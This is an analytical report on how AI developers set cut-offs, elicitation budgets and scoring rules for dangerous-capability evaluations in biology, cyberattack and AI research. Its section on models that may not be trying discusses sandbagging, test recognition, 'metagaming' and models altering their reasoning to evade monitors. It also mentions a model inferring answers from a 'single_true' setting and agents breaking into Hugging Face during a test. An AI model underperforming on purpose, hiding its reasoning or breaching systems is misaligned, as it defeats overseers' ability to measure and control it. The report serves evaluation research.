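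No model could have reached the upper cut-off in this trial. Five times the control group's score of 25% is 125%, and a plan can't score more than 100%. If raw uplift means the difference between the two groups' scores, even perfect plans would have achieved at most 0.75. Both conditions would have been attainable only if the control group had scored 20% or less. The problem probably arose because Anthropic derived its cut-offs from an analysis of real-world risk. An attacker's chance of success could easily rise fivefold from 1%, but a plan's score can't rise fivefold from 25%. Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker proxy for real attacks and said it used a similar cut-off anyway to be conservative, but this made the upper cut-off less conservative.

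The verdict therefore depended on the lower cut-off, an uplift of 2.8. With a control score of 25%, that corresponds to a score of 70%, and Opus 4 fell seven percentage points short. The risk was acceptable under the stated rule, but Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close" to the cut-off that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards. Anthropic was right to be careful. However, it did not define "sufficiently close", so another team could have treated the same result as a pass.

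A ratio is also very sensitive to the control group's score. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4 would have reached exactly 2.8. In a group of ten, one person scoring 25 points lower would make that difference.

Anthropic reported the group averages as 25% ± 13%, 42% ± 11% and 63% ± 13%, without explaining in the text what the margins are. They could be standard deviations, which describe how much individual participants differed, or 95% confidence intervals for the averages. Assuming nine people in each group, approximate 95% intervals for the uplift are as follows:

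| Meaning of the ± figures | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation among participants | 1.2 to 2.5 | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| 95% interval for the group average | 1.0 to 3.0 | 1.4 to 4.4 |

Opus 4 could be above 2.8 on either reading, which supports Anthropic's decision. But Sonnet 4 is clearly below the cut-off only on the first reading. Anthropic concluded from the trial that Sonnet 4 did not meet the threshold, and released it without the stricter safeguards. It also noted that the participants had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released.

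Every participant's plan had at least one critical failure, including the plans written with Opus 4. A group can more than double its score on a list of steps without anyone producing a plan that would work, so the uplift in points may overstate the added danger. But real attackers could spend longer than two days and correct their mistakes.

### A middle zone

Anthropic divided its tests into rule-out tests, where a low score is meant to show that a model lacks an ability, and rule-in tests, where a high score is meant to show that it has one. Two long virology tasks served both purposes. In them, the model had to design a workflow and laboratory protocols for obtaining a virus. A score below 50% would rule out the dangerous ability, a score above 80% would rule it in, and a score in between would require further evaluation.

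Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task and 72% on the second. The first result was above the rule-in line, but Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both in the middle zone. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold", but a model has to score below 50% to be ruled out by this test. On the SecureBio virology questions, Sonnet 4 scored above Anthropic's cut-off, which was the average expert's score.

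Anthropic had other reasons for its decision about Sonnet 4. Deloitte's experts spent three days trying to get dangerous help from the models and found that Sonnet 4 was similar to its predecessor and clearly weaker than Opus 4. The uplift trial also supported the decision. These reasons may well have been good enough, but the card does not rank the tests by importance, so a reader can't tell how Anthropic weighed a clear result on one against an unclear result on another. On the bioweapons questions, the two models both scored 17 out of 33, although Anthropic warned that human grading made that test unreliable.

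### Safeguards without a finding

Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of security measures and protections against misuse. It stressed that it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, but said it "cannot clearly rule out" the possibility. It called the safeguards precautionary and provisional.

Versions of this phrase have since become common. As a precaution, OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology, and it says laboratory studies could still change that conclusion. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, but it went on to make a firm finding.

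Precautionary safeguards can be just as good for the public as required ones. The developer also avoids a long argument about whether the model has an ability, during which it would have to either delay the release or go ahead without safeguards. Proper uplift trials take a lot of time and people, so a rule that required one before any safeguards applied would be worse.

The drawback is that a developer that has already applied the safeguards may never find out whether the model needed them, because it has little practical reason to spend months on the question. Without a finding, nobody learns whether the tests gave the right warning, so the next cut-offs rest on the same guesses as the last. A finding can also trigger other duties, such as the external review that Anthropic's current policy attaches to its threshold for automated research.

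When a developer treats a threshold as reached as a precaution, the difficult decision also moves to the next threshold, where the safeguards are more burdensome. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5, a 2026 model, as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

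Anthropic applied a different decision rule to Mythos 5 than to Opus 4. In 2025, it adopted the stricter safeguards for Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold. With Mythos 5, it acknowledged considerable doubt about the higher threshold, CB-2, but still placed the model below it. The difference may be justified, because CB-2 requires more than significant help. The model has to let a team do without a very rare kind of specialist. But someone who had inferred from the Opus 4 card that Anthropic treats a model as over a threshold when in doubt would have expected a different decision.

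### Google's cyber alert

Google's alert thresholds sit between a clean result and a finding that a model has reached a critical level. Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattack. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses such documents, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro at cyber tasks. It also reached the alert threshold but did not provide the uplift required for the critical level.

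The first alert is useful information, but the second is much less so, because a model that is better than one that set off the alert will normally set it off too. Suppose the alert is at 65 points and the critical level corresponds to 80. If one model scores 66 and the next scores 78, Google can truthfully say that both reached the alert but not the critical level, even though the first is 14 points away from that level and the second only two. After an alert, readers need to know how far the model is from the critical level, and they can't learn that from the two verdicts alone.

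Google said it continued to deploy mitigations against cyber misuse, so here too the safeguards came before any finding that the model had reached the critical level. This makes an error of a few points less serious, but it also makes the safety of the release depend more on how well the safeguards work, which capability tests do not measure.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, reflects that change. Google assesses Argon against the critical level for cyberattack, with separate sections on threat models, elicitation and external testing. In another chapter, it tests whether its safeguards cover dangerous cyber requests and withstand jailbreaks. An auditor would have to check both parts. If the safeguards are meant to make up for uncertainty about the model's ability, evidence that they stop ordinary users is not enough, because a capable attacker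 will try to get around them.

### Do the companies explain their conclusions?

A developer can publish a score and a cut-off without explaining its verdict. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argued that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported results that often looked strong, then declared their models safe without showing how the results supported that conclusion.

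OpenAI's model o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of the High threshold without explaining why they were not over it. Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave cut-offs for many tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which ones the decision relied on. Stein-Perlman called the cut-offs for the uplift trial and the bioweapons questions absurd. The arithmetic above supports that judgement, at least for the trial's upper cut-off.

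The cyber results were no clearer. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 generally did better than an earlier model on three simulated networks. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the earlier model had already passed two of the three, so Opus 4 must have done very well, yet Anthropic considered dangerous ability ruled out. Stein-Perlman wanted only for companies to explain how they interpret their results and what results would change their minds.

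One reader replied that very high cut-offs might be necessary because short tests leave out much of what makes real work difficult, such as remembering and learning over a long project. That is a fair reason to distrust high scores, but a company that distrusts its tests that much can't use them to show that a model is safe, wherever it sets the cut-off, and would need other evidence.

OpenAI's biology assessments are now much better than those Stein-Perlman criticised. In both 2026 cards, OpenAI names the obstacle it thinks novices face, describes the tests that address it, gives a cut-off for each test and explains what kind of study might change its conclusion. But it has still not explained how a score on written questions translates into a novice's chance of success.

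OpenAI's reasoning about cyber risk has also improved, though it still uses no cut-offs. In July, OpenAI explained that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical because it could find flaws and build pieces of attacks, but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. Readers could tell from this what would change OpenAI's mind. Two months later, its experts saw Astra complete such attacks, and OpenAI reached a different verdict. A written explanation can therefore partly serve as a cut-off if it describes a result the company could observe.

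Anthropic's 2026 cards are mixed by this standard. Anthropic acknowledges doubt about Mythos 5 and the CB-2 threshold, which is more candid than simply stating that the model is below it and helps readers see what to question. But in the summary of the Claude Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reports the cyber results by comparison with other Claude models, saying that Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 and is well ahead of Claude Opus 5 on almost every test. Stein-Perlman objected to the same kind of comparison in 2025, when Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4. Knowing which of two models is stronger doesn't establish whether either is safe.

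Google's Argon report gives threat models, an assessment and a conclusion for each kind of misuse, much as Stein-Perlman might have wished. The statement about Gemini 3.1 Pro is closer to the old pattern, since "the levels of uplift required" means little to a reader who doesn't know what those levels are.

### When the tests run out

A test can become useless for ruling out danger long before a model gets every question right. Anthropic called the SecureBio virology test saturated in 2025 because even its previous model had passed the expert average. More than a year later, Astra scored only 55.8% on the same kind of questions, so such questions could still measure progress.

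Companies do not always handle the change consistently. Stein-Perlman found that when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it declared LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory work, saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In the next system card, Anthropic reported that its new models scored below the cut-off on this test and did not mention its earlier statement.

OpenAI has retired the two automated tests it used for High cyber ability because models had saturated them. It adopted harder benchmarks, but its finding about Astra also relied heavily on experts watching the model work. Experts can notice things that a benchmark misses, such as a target without its usual protections, but their judgement is harder to repeat because another group might choose other targets or stop at a different point.

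In biology, OpenAI now uses expert opinion to set the cut-offs as well. In its tests of Critical ability, a model must predict experimental results, such as how mutations change a protein or which mutations will appear in a virus that infects bacteria. OpenAI says cut-offs for all three new tests are difficult to set, and that it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts for each. For the virus test, it also used a statistical baseline.

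| Test of Critical biology ability | Astra | Version that doesn't refuse | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of engineered viral shells | 0.528 | Not stated | 0.600 |
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus and its host (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra was below the Critical cut-off on all four. These cut-offs are based on what a few people think would be worrying, whereas the human baselines in the High tests are based on what experts could do. OpenAI does not give the spread of the experts' answers for the Critical cut-offs. If all 14 chose figures near 0.60 for the protein test, Astra's score of 0.40 is reassuring, but if their answers ranged from 0.30 to 0.90, some of them would already consider the model dangerous.

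On the oldest of the four tests, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra scored 0.528, 0.529 and 0.528. The models may have stopped improving at this task, or something in the task may be limiting their scores. In the second case, the test would not detect even a sharp rise in their wider ability in biology.

One of the tests OpenAI retired shows how a low score can mislead. The model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Astra scored 0%, against a cut-off of 30%. Picking one protein at random each time would score about 20%, so Astra's score probably reflects how it approached the task as well as what it knew about proteins. OpenAI also found that some versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers from a setting whose name contained "single_true".

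Developers rely most on judgement when they assess automated AI research. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4 included a staff survey like the one that METR later criticised. For Mythos 5, Anthropic based its conclusion partly on comparing the model with its engineers, and judged it well below their level. The "holistic assessment" in Google's report on Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI had begun to automate some parts of the work. The companies' own employees are best placed to judge this, but they may disagree about what counts as significant, and their employer has an interest in the answer.

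## How hard the testers must try: specifying elicitation

A developer can publish its tasks, scores and cut-offs without saying how hard its testers worked to get the scores. The Future of Life Institute looked at what eight developers had reported about elicitation for their leading models of 2025. It found no such information from five of them (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba). OpenAI named several techniques but did not always specify which evaluations it had used them in.

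The omission matters most when a developer relies on a low score to show that a model is safe.

### Two scores that came out too low

Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) tested whether language models could exploit buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory. Each model was given a program and had to reply with only an input that would exploit it, without written reasoning or tools. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1. From this and similar tests, the paper concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence.

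Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google, repeated the test. They let the model reason, gave it a code browser, a debugger and a Python interpreter, and allowed it up to 16 steps per attempt.

| GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer overflow tests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, as rerun at Google | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| With reasoning and tools | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

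People often describe this as a rise from 5% to 100%. Most of the increase came from the reasoning and tools, and the rest came from extra attempts. With Meta's prompt, even 20 attempts produced only partial solutions.

Meta's test could not support its conclusion about the danger, because a model that had the skill scored almost as badly as one that lacked it. The conclusion may still have been right. Glazunov and Brand thought models needed substantial progress before they would matter to a security researcher's daily work, much of which is finding the right place to look.

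Anthropic's scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, raise a similar doubt. A score of 0 matches the solution the model starts with, and a score of 1 matches an expert's. In its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported an average of 0.24 on four of the tasks. Stein-Perlman pointed out in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that the previous model had scored 0.21 when Anthropic ran these tasks and 0.51 when METR did. That difference of 0.30 is ten times the 0.03 by which the new model beat the previous one in Anthropic's own tests.

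Anthropic wrote that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in infrastructure, but did not explain further. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman acknowledged not having investigated how METR reported results, which seemed complicated. If, for instance, METR counted the best of several runs and Anthropic took an average, part of the gap between their scores would come from the scoring method. Anthropic could have cleared this up by describing both scoring methods.

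On another test in the same card, Anthropic's cut-off was a success rate of 20%, or 6 of 30 runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 4, so slightly better elicitation could have changed the result.

### Which model, and does it refuse?

A developer should name the exact version it tested. In 2026, Anthropic gave two versions of its Mythos Preview model to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. The newer version became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The name "Mythos Preview" alone does not identify which version produced a result.

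The developer should also state whether it removed the model's refusals. Someone who steals the model can train it not to refuse, and a persistent user may find a jailbreak, so to match either one, testers need a copy that doesn't refuse, with all filters off. But the training that removes refusals may also make a model slightly less capable. On OpenAI's protein test, for example, the copy of Astra that doesn't refuse did slightly worse than the ordinary version, although chance could explain the difference. The safest rule is to test both versions and use the higher score.

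### Prompt and software

Glazunov and Brand at first followed Meta and did not tell the models that the program contained a flaw to exploit. They then added a sentence that any real attacker would have included, telling the model to find the vulnerability and exploit it. With that sentence, Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, scored 0.72 over 20 attempts, up from 0.26 without it.

Testers should therefore write prompts at least as good as those an attacker could write after some practice or copy from someone else. Anthropic's testers read failed attempts and rewrote their prompts to address them. If testers do this with the same tasks they later use for scoring, they may write hints to the answers into their prompts. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns of a similar risk when testers adapt their software to each model. A specification should require separate practice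 tasks and state how long testers must work on them.

The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, also affects the score. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed scores on a bug-fixing benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports smaller differences, between 0 and 8 points, and only the largest was clearly more than chance. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did no better with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools than with METR's default scaffolding.

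A model with no tools can therefore look far weaker than it is, while switching from one competent scaffold to another usually changes its score less. But *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that scaffolds differ by up to 40 times in the tokens they use per solved task. If a test allows 5 million tokens, the same model will solve a task with a scaffold that needs 1 million and fail it with one that needs 40 million.

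Testers should give the model the tools that the attacker could get. For a criminal group, these include public hacking software and the internet. Google withheld internet access from Gemini 2.5 Pro during its hacking challenges for security reasons. That precaution looks sensible after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, but the resulting score applies to an attacker without internet access. Testers could partly make up for this by giving the model an offline copy of public documentation.

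### Tokens and time

The best evidence on budgets comes from McFadyen and colleagues at AISI. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, running each task five times in each of two conditions. They let the models submit answers repeatedly and raised the token limits above the usual levels.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Raised to | Average gain in points |
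|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains also varied widely from model to model. The size of the usual budget did not predict which benchmarks would improve, since HealthBench has the smallest budget and hardly improved.

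Models do perform better on cyber tasks when given larger token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed earlier results for ten models on 71 hacking challenges, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a likely reason. The number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A small token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and thresholds often concern those tasks. An expert would need roughly 20 hours for AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. No model completed it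 with a budget below 30 million tokens, so testers who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could do it.

AISI also estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, this estimate rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. If a developer set its threshold at a working day, these models would fall below it with the smaller budget and exceed it with the larger one.

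Newer models gain more from large token budgets, so tests with a small budget also understate the speed of progress. Among models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Faster progress affects how large the safety buffer must be. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI had estimated with the smaller budget, it grows 2.4-fold in six months. If the trend is 60% steeper, it grows about 4.1-fold.

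AISI has kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens for some purposes, because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate their time horizons. The limit is reasonable for comparing models, but a developer that wants to rule out a capability needs a larger budget.

A specification also has to cover what feedback the model gets. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they did not. A hacker finds out at once whether an exploit works, so immediate feedback is realistic in a hacking test. Someone trying to grow a virus might wait weeks for a result, so immediate feedback would give the model help that this person lacks.

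Finally, testers have to divide the budget between runs. For its AI research tests, Google used either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, both about 32 hours in total. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving with more tokens, but the gains shrank, and beyond a certain point starting afresh helped more than continuing. Testers should find that point on the practice tasks before they fix the length of a run.

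### Further training and expert help

Training a model for a particular kind of task can bring out more of its ability than a better prompt would. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), training on synthetic hacking sessions raised the single-attempt success rate of Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, from 2.0% to 7.7% on one set of challenges. Giving the untrained model a second attempt added only one percentage point.

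An attacker can train a model further only with a copy of it or access to a service for training it. A developer that publishes its model's weights should therefore always test a copy that has been trained further. I think a developer that keeps the weights private should do the same when the threshold determines how well it must guard them, because a thief could train the stolen model. The specification should state the number of training examples and the amount of computation, and require that the test tasks be kept out of the training data.

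Expert help is harder to specify. An expert can choose a promising target, split a job into parts or notice a mistake, and the specification should list which of these the expert may do. OpenAI did not let its experts steer Astra, which suits a threshold about what a model can do alone. If the threshold is about help for skilled attackers, the expert should be free to steer the model, as those attackers would.

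Experts can also put their knowledge into software for others to use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of Anthropic's four custom network challenges with ordinary hacking tools, even in 30 attempts. With Incalmo, a program that handles the low-level steps of an attack, the model extracted all the target data from two of three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, with five attempts at each. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, and Anthropic noted that Incalmo did not yet work outside such scenarios. But a more general program of this kind would give a novice some of an expert's help without contact with an expert.

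### Knowing when to stop

Testers can never prove that they have found a model's best performance, but they can check whether more effort still raises the score. McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the token budget:

remaining growth = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

They consider growth weak if it is below 1 point for each tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, this means the last doubling of tokens must add less than about 0.3 points. With 71 tasks and five runs at each, one success is worth 0.28 points, so growth still counts as weak if the last doubling adds one success, but not if it adds two. With 12 tasks and five runs at each, one success is worth 1.7 points, so a single added success counts as continued growth. With so few tasks, a flat curve is not very reassuring either, because the test may have no tasks that are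 only slightly too hard for the model.

A curve can also flatten because of a limit the testers imposed. Glazunov and Brand expected the score with Meta's buffer overflow prompt to level off at around 0.50, no matter how many attempts they made. A tester who saw that plateau might have concluded that GPT-4 Turbo could not fully exploit a buffer overflow, but it solved every one when given tools and ten attempts. Testers should vary the prompt and tools as well as the number of tokens before they call a result stable.

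Reading failed transcripts helps to distinguish a weak model from a bad test. Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to stop early in its simulated networks, after extracting only part of the data, which a user could fix by telling it to continue. Suppose a model fails 60 of 100 tasks, and reviewers blame 20 of the failures on early stopping, broken tools or badly formatted answers. The model scores 40%, but it might be able to complete as many as 60 of the tasks. Successful transcripts need to be read too. Glazunov and Brand found that some problems in another of Meta's tests had an unintended easy solution. When they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

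An outside team is a good check on the developer's elicitation because its members will have different testing habits. Stein-Perlman could spot the RE-Bench gap only because METR had run the same tasks. If the outside team gets a higher score with the same model and budget, the developer should use that score.

AISI has released a tool called optstop that uses a different kind of stopping rule, ending an evaluation when its estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves money, but a precise estimate can still be far too low. For example, running Meta's original prompt thousands of times would have produced a very precise score close to zero.

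Irregular has proposed looking at cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI suggests that testers can look for the budget at which this cost is lowest. That is a sensible way to avoid waste, but some attackers would pay more per success. Suppose a run with a small budget costs $2 and succeeds 20% of the time, while a run with a large budget costs $10 and succeeds 30% of the time. The larger budget raises the cost per success from $10 to about $33, which would hardly deter a criminal who expects to steal $100,000.

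High token use does not prove that testers tried hard. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score on one security benchmark using roughly a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used.

Even careful testers need a margin for what users will discover later. Google's researchers overturned Meta's result in two months, using a model that Meta had already tested. Testers can choose the margin by looking at how much the last few rounds of work on prompts and tools raised the score. If each round was still adding 3 points, a margin of 1 point is too small.

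### When the model may not be trying

Everything above assumes that the model performs as well as it can. A model might deliberately underperform, for example if it has learned in training that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions. It might also recognise a test and behave differently than it would with a real user. In either case, a low score would not show that the model lacks the ability, and a larger token budget might not reveal it.

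In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how people will grade, reward or monitor it. Testers can search transcripts for metagaming if the model doesn't hide it. OpenAI measured how often models could follow instructions to alter their written reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Transcripts are still useful evidence at those rates, but they will become less useful if the rates keep rising.

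A model's failure at a task its predecessor could do is also a reason to look more closely, but it isn't proof of underperformance, because AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. Further training is a stronger check, because a model that becomes good at a task after training on a few correct examples probably had most of the ability already. A developer should report which of these checks it made, and should not use a low score to rule out a capability while signs of underperformance remain unexplained.

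### Whose effort to match

A developer could object that hardly any misuser would try as hard as maximal elicitation requires. Few criminals build their own scaffolds, train stolen models or spend weeks on prompts. If testers do all of this, they may put a model over a threshold because of abilities that almost nobody could use, and ordinary users will face unnecessary safeguards.

Anthropic's uplift trial for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, designed much like the later one for Opus 4, shows how much results depend on the user. Anthropic employees who had the model's help averaged 57%, but one scored 91%. The average better reflects a typical user, but the harm might come from the most skilled one.

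The objection is much weaker for token limits. AISI found that giving models more tokens in its simulated attacks took "no specific technical sophistication from the operator". With a limit of 50 million tokens on its hacking challenges, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60.

A policy should name the actor it is meant to guard against, and testers should match what that actor could do. McFadyen and colleagues note that scores at high token budgets are informative about well-resourced attackers, and scores at low budgets about misusers with fewer resources. Testers can get both from the same runs by recording how many tokens each success took. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. With a cut-off of 20%, that model would correctly be placed below the threshold for an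 actor limited to 2 million tokens and above it for one who can use 50 million.

### A sample clause

This clause is for a threshold about cyberattack, and its numbers are invented.

> The actor is a criminal group of five people with ordinary hacking skills and $100,000. They use the model through paid accounts and have found a way around its safeguards, but they cannot train it. Testers run the release version and a copy that doesn't refuse, with all filters off, and use the higher score. They give the model a command line, a debugger and an offline copy of public security documentation. They choose the best of three public scaffolds on 40 practice tasks, then spend at least 20 working days improving the prompts and tools on those tasks only. The test uses 100 other tasks, with five runs per task and up to 50 million tokens per run. Testers tell the model whether an exploit worked but give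 it no other hints or help during a run. After the 20 days, they may stop improving the set-up once a new prompt, a new tool and a new run length have each added less than 2 points on the practice tasks, and two reviewers have read 50 failed practice runs and blamed no more than five on the set-up. If the test score at 50 million tokens is more than 1 point above the score at 25 million, testers double the budget and continue the same runs, repeating this until a doubling adds 1 point or less or the budget reaches 200 million tokens. If the last doubling still adds more than 1 point, the developer may not use the score to rule out the capability. An outside team then spends ten working days on its own set-up, using the same practice tasks, and runs the test with the same final budget. The higher of the two teams' scores counts. The developer adds 5 points for methods that users may discover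 before the next assessment, and compares the total with the cut-off.

At the average price AISI paid, the 500 runs for one version of the model would cost about $5,000 with a limit of 50 million tokens, and about $20,000 with a limit of 200 million if the cost rises in proportion.

Suppose the cut-off is 40%. A model scores 31% at 25 million tokens and 34% at 50 million, so the testers keep doubling the budget. The score rises to 36% at 100 million and 36.5% at 200 million, where they stop. The outside team gets 36%. The testers add a 5-point margin to the higher score, which gives 41.5%, so the model counts as above the cut-off. If they had stopped at 25 million tokens and added no margin, they would have placed the model 9 points below the cut-off.

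## Attempts per task and how results are combined

Testers record whether each attempt at each task succeeded, then combine these results into a score. Different ways of combining them can give very different scores. In May 2025, Google raised its published AI research score for a Gemini model from about 0.15 to 0.73 by recalculating it.

### Four ways to score the same attempts

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its average success rate per attempt, called pass@1, is 10%.

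Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of failure is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the model has a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt, it fails ten times in a row with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. It therefore succeeds at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time.

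That figure is only useful to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. Otherwise a person or program has to pick one attempt, and the relevant score is how often that pick is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested a model on 164 programming problems. It solved 37.7% of them with one attempt each, and with 100 attempts it produced at least one correct program for 77.5%. Picking the one program out of 100 to which the model gave the highest average probability per token raised the share solved from 37.7% to only 44.5%, about a sixth of the possible gain.

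The strictest scores require success on most attempts, or on all of them. The chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k. This is how the scores compare for ten independent attempts at one task:

| Chance per attempt | At least one success | At least six successes | Ten successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 0.01% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 80% | Almost 100% | 97% | 11% |
| 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 60% |

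The gap is just as wide for real models. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), each model attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but only 17.6% every time. It would be far above a 50% cut-off on the first measure and far below it on the second. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success rate (58.3%), but second by the share of tasks solved on all 20 attempts (46.9%).

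If testers give partial credit, they also need a pass mark for each attempt. *Claw-Eval* (2026) used 0.75 and found that the ranking of models hardly changed with marks between 0.70 and 0.80, but changed more at 0.90. A stable ranking is only mildly reassuring for a safety threshold, because a stricter pass mark can lower every model's score below the threshold without changing their order.

### Estimating pass@k

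Testers don't know p, so they estimate it from c successes in n attempts. Chen and colleagues show that putting c ÷ n into the formula above gives a biased estimate of pass@k. The estimate is too low on average, because overestimating p raises it less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

The standard estimator instead considers every way of picking k of the n attempts, and finds the share of these picks that contain at least one success:

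estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts and testers want pass@10. If they pick 10 attempts at random, the chance of missing both successes is 10/20 × 9/19, or about 24%, so the estimate is 76%. The shortcut would have given 65%. Testers calculate the estimate for each task and then average the results.

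The pass@k estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, but it needs at least k attempts per task. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a proof that no unbiased estimator exists with fewer. A developer that makes five attempts per task therefore can't estimate pass@10 without further assumptions about the model.

If every attempt fails, the estimated success rate is zero, and so is the usual estimate of its error. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that the true rate may still be above zero. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt will often fail ten times in a row, but someone who can make 100 attempts with it will almost certainly succeed at least once.

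The corresponding estimator for success on all k attempts is C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), which can be very unstable when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, for which the estimated chance of eight successes in a row is 2.2%. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is about 17%. One more success in the ten trials would have raised the estimate to 20%, and two more to 100%. Measuring reliability well therefore requires many more than k attempts.

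*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many papers report only pass@1, too often from a single run, and rarely state the number of runs. If developers published the number of attempts (n) and successes (c) for every task, readers could calculate whichever score they wanted.

### When retries help less than expected

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) treats a suite's pass@k as the average of a separate curve for each task, and those curves may differ greatly. A common mistake is to put a model's average success rate across the suite into the formula for one task. Suppose two models both average 10%. One has a 10% chance on every task, so its pass@10 is 65%. The other always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, so its pass@10 is still 10%.

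On one group of analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), Astra's score was the same whether it had to succeed in at least one of three attempts or in all three. It solved each task either every time or never, so retries did not raise its score.

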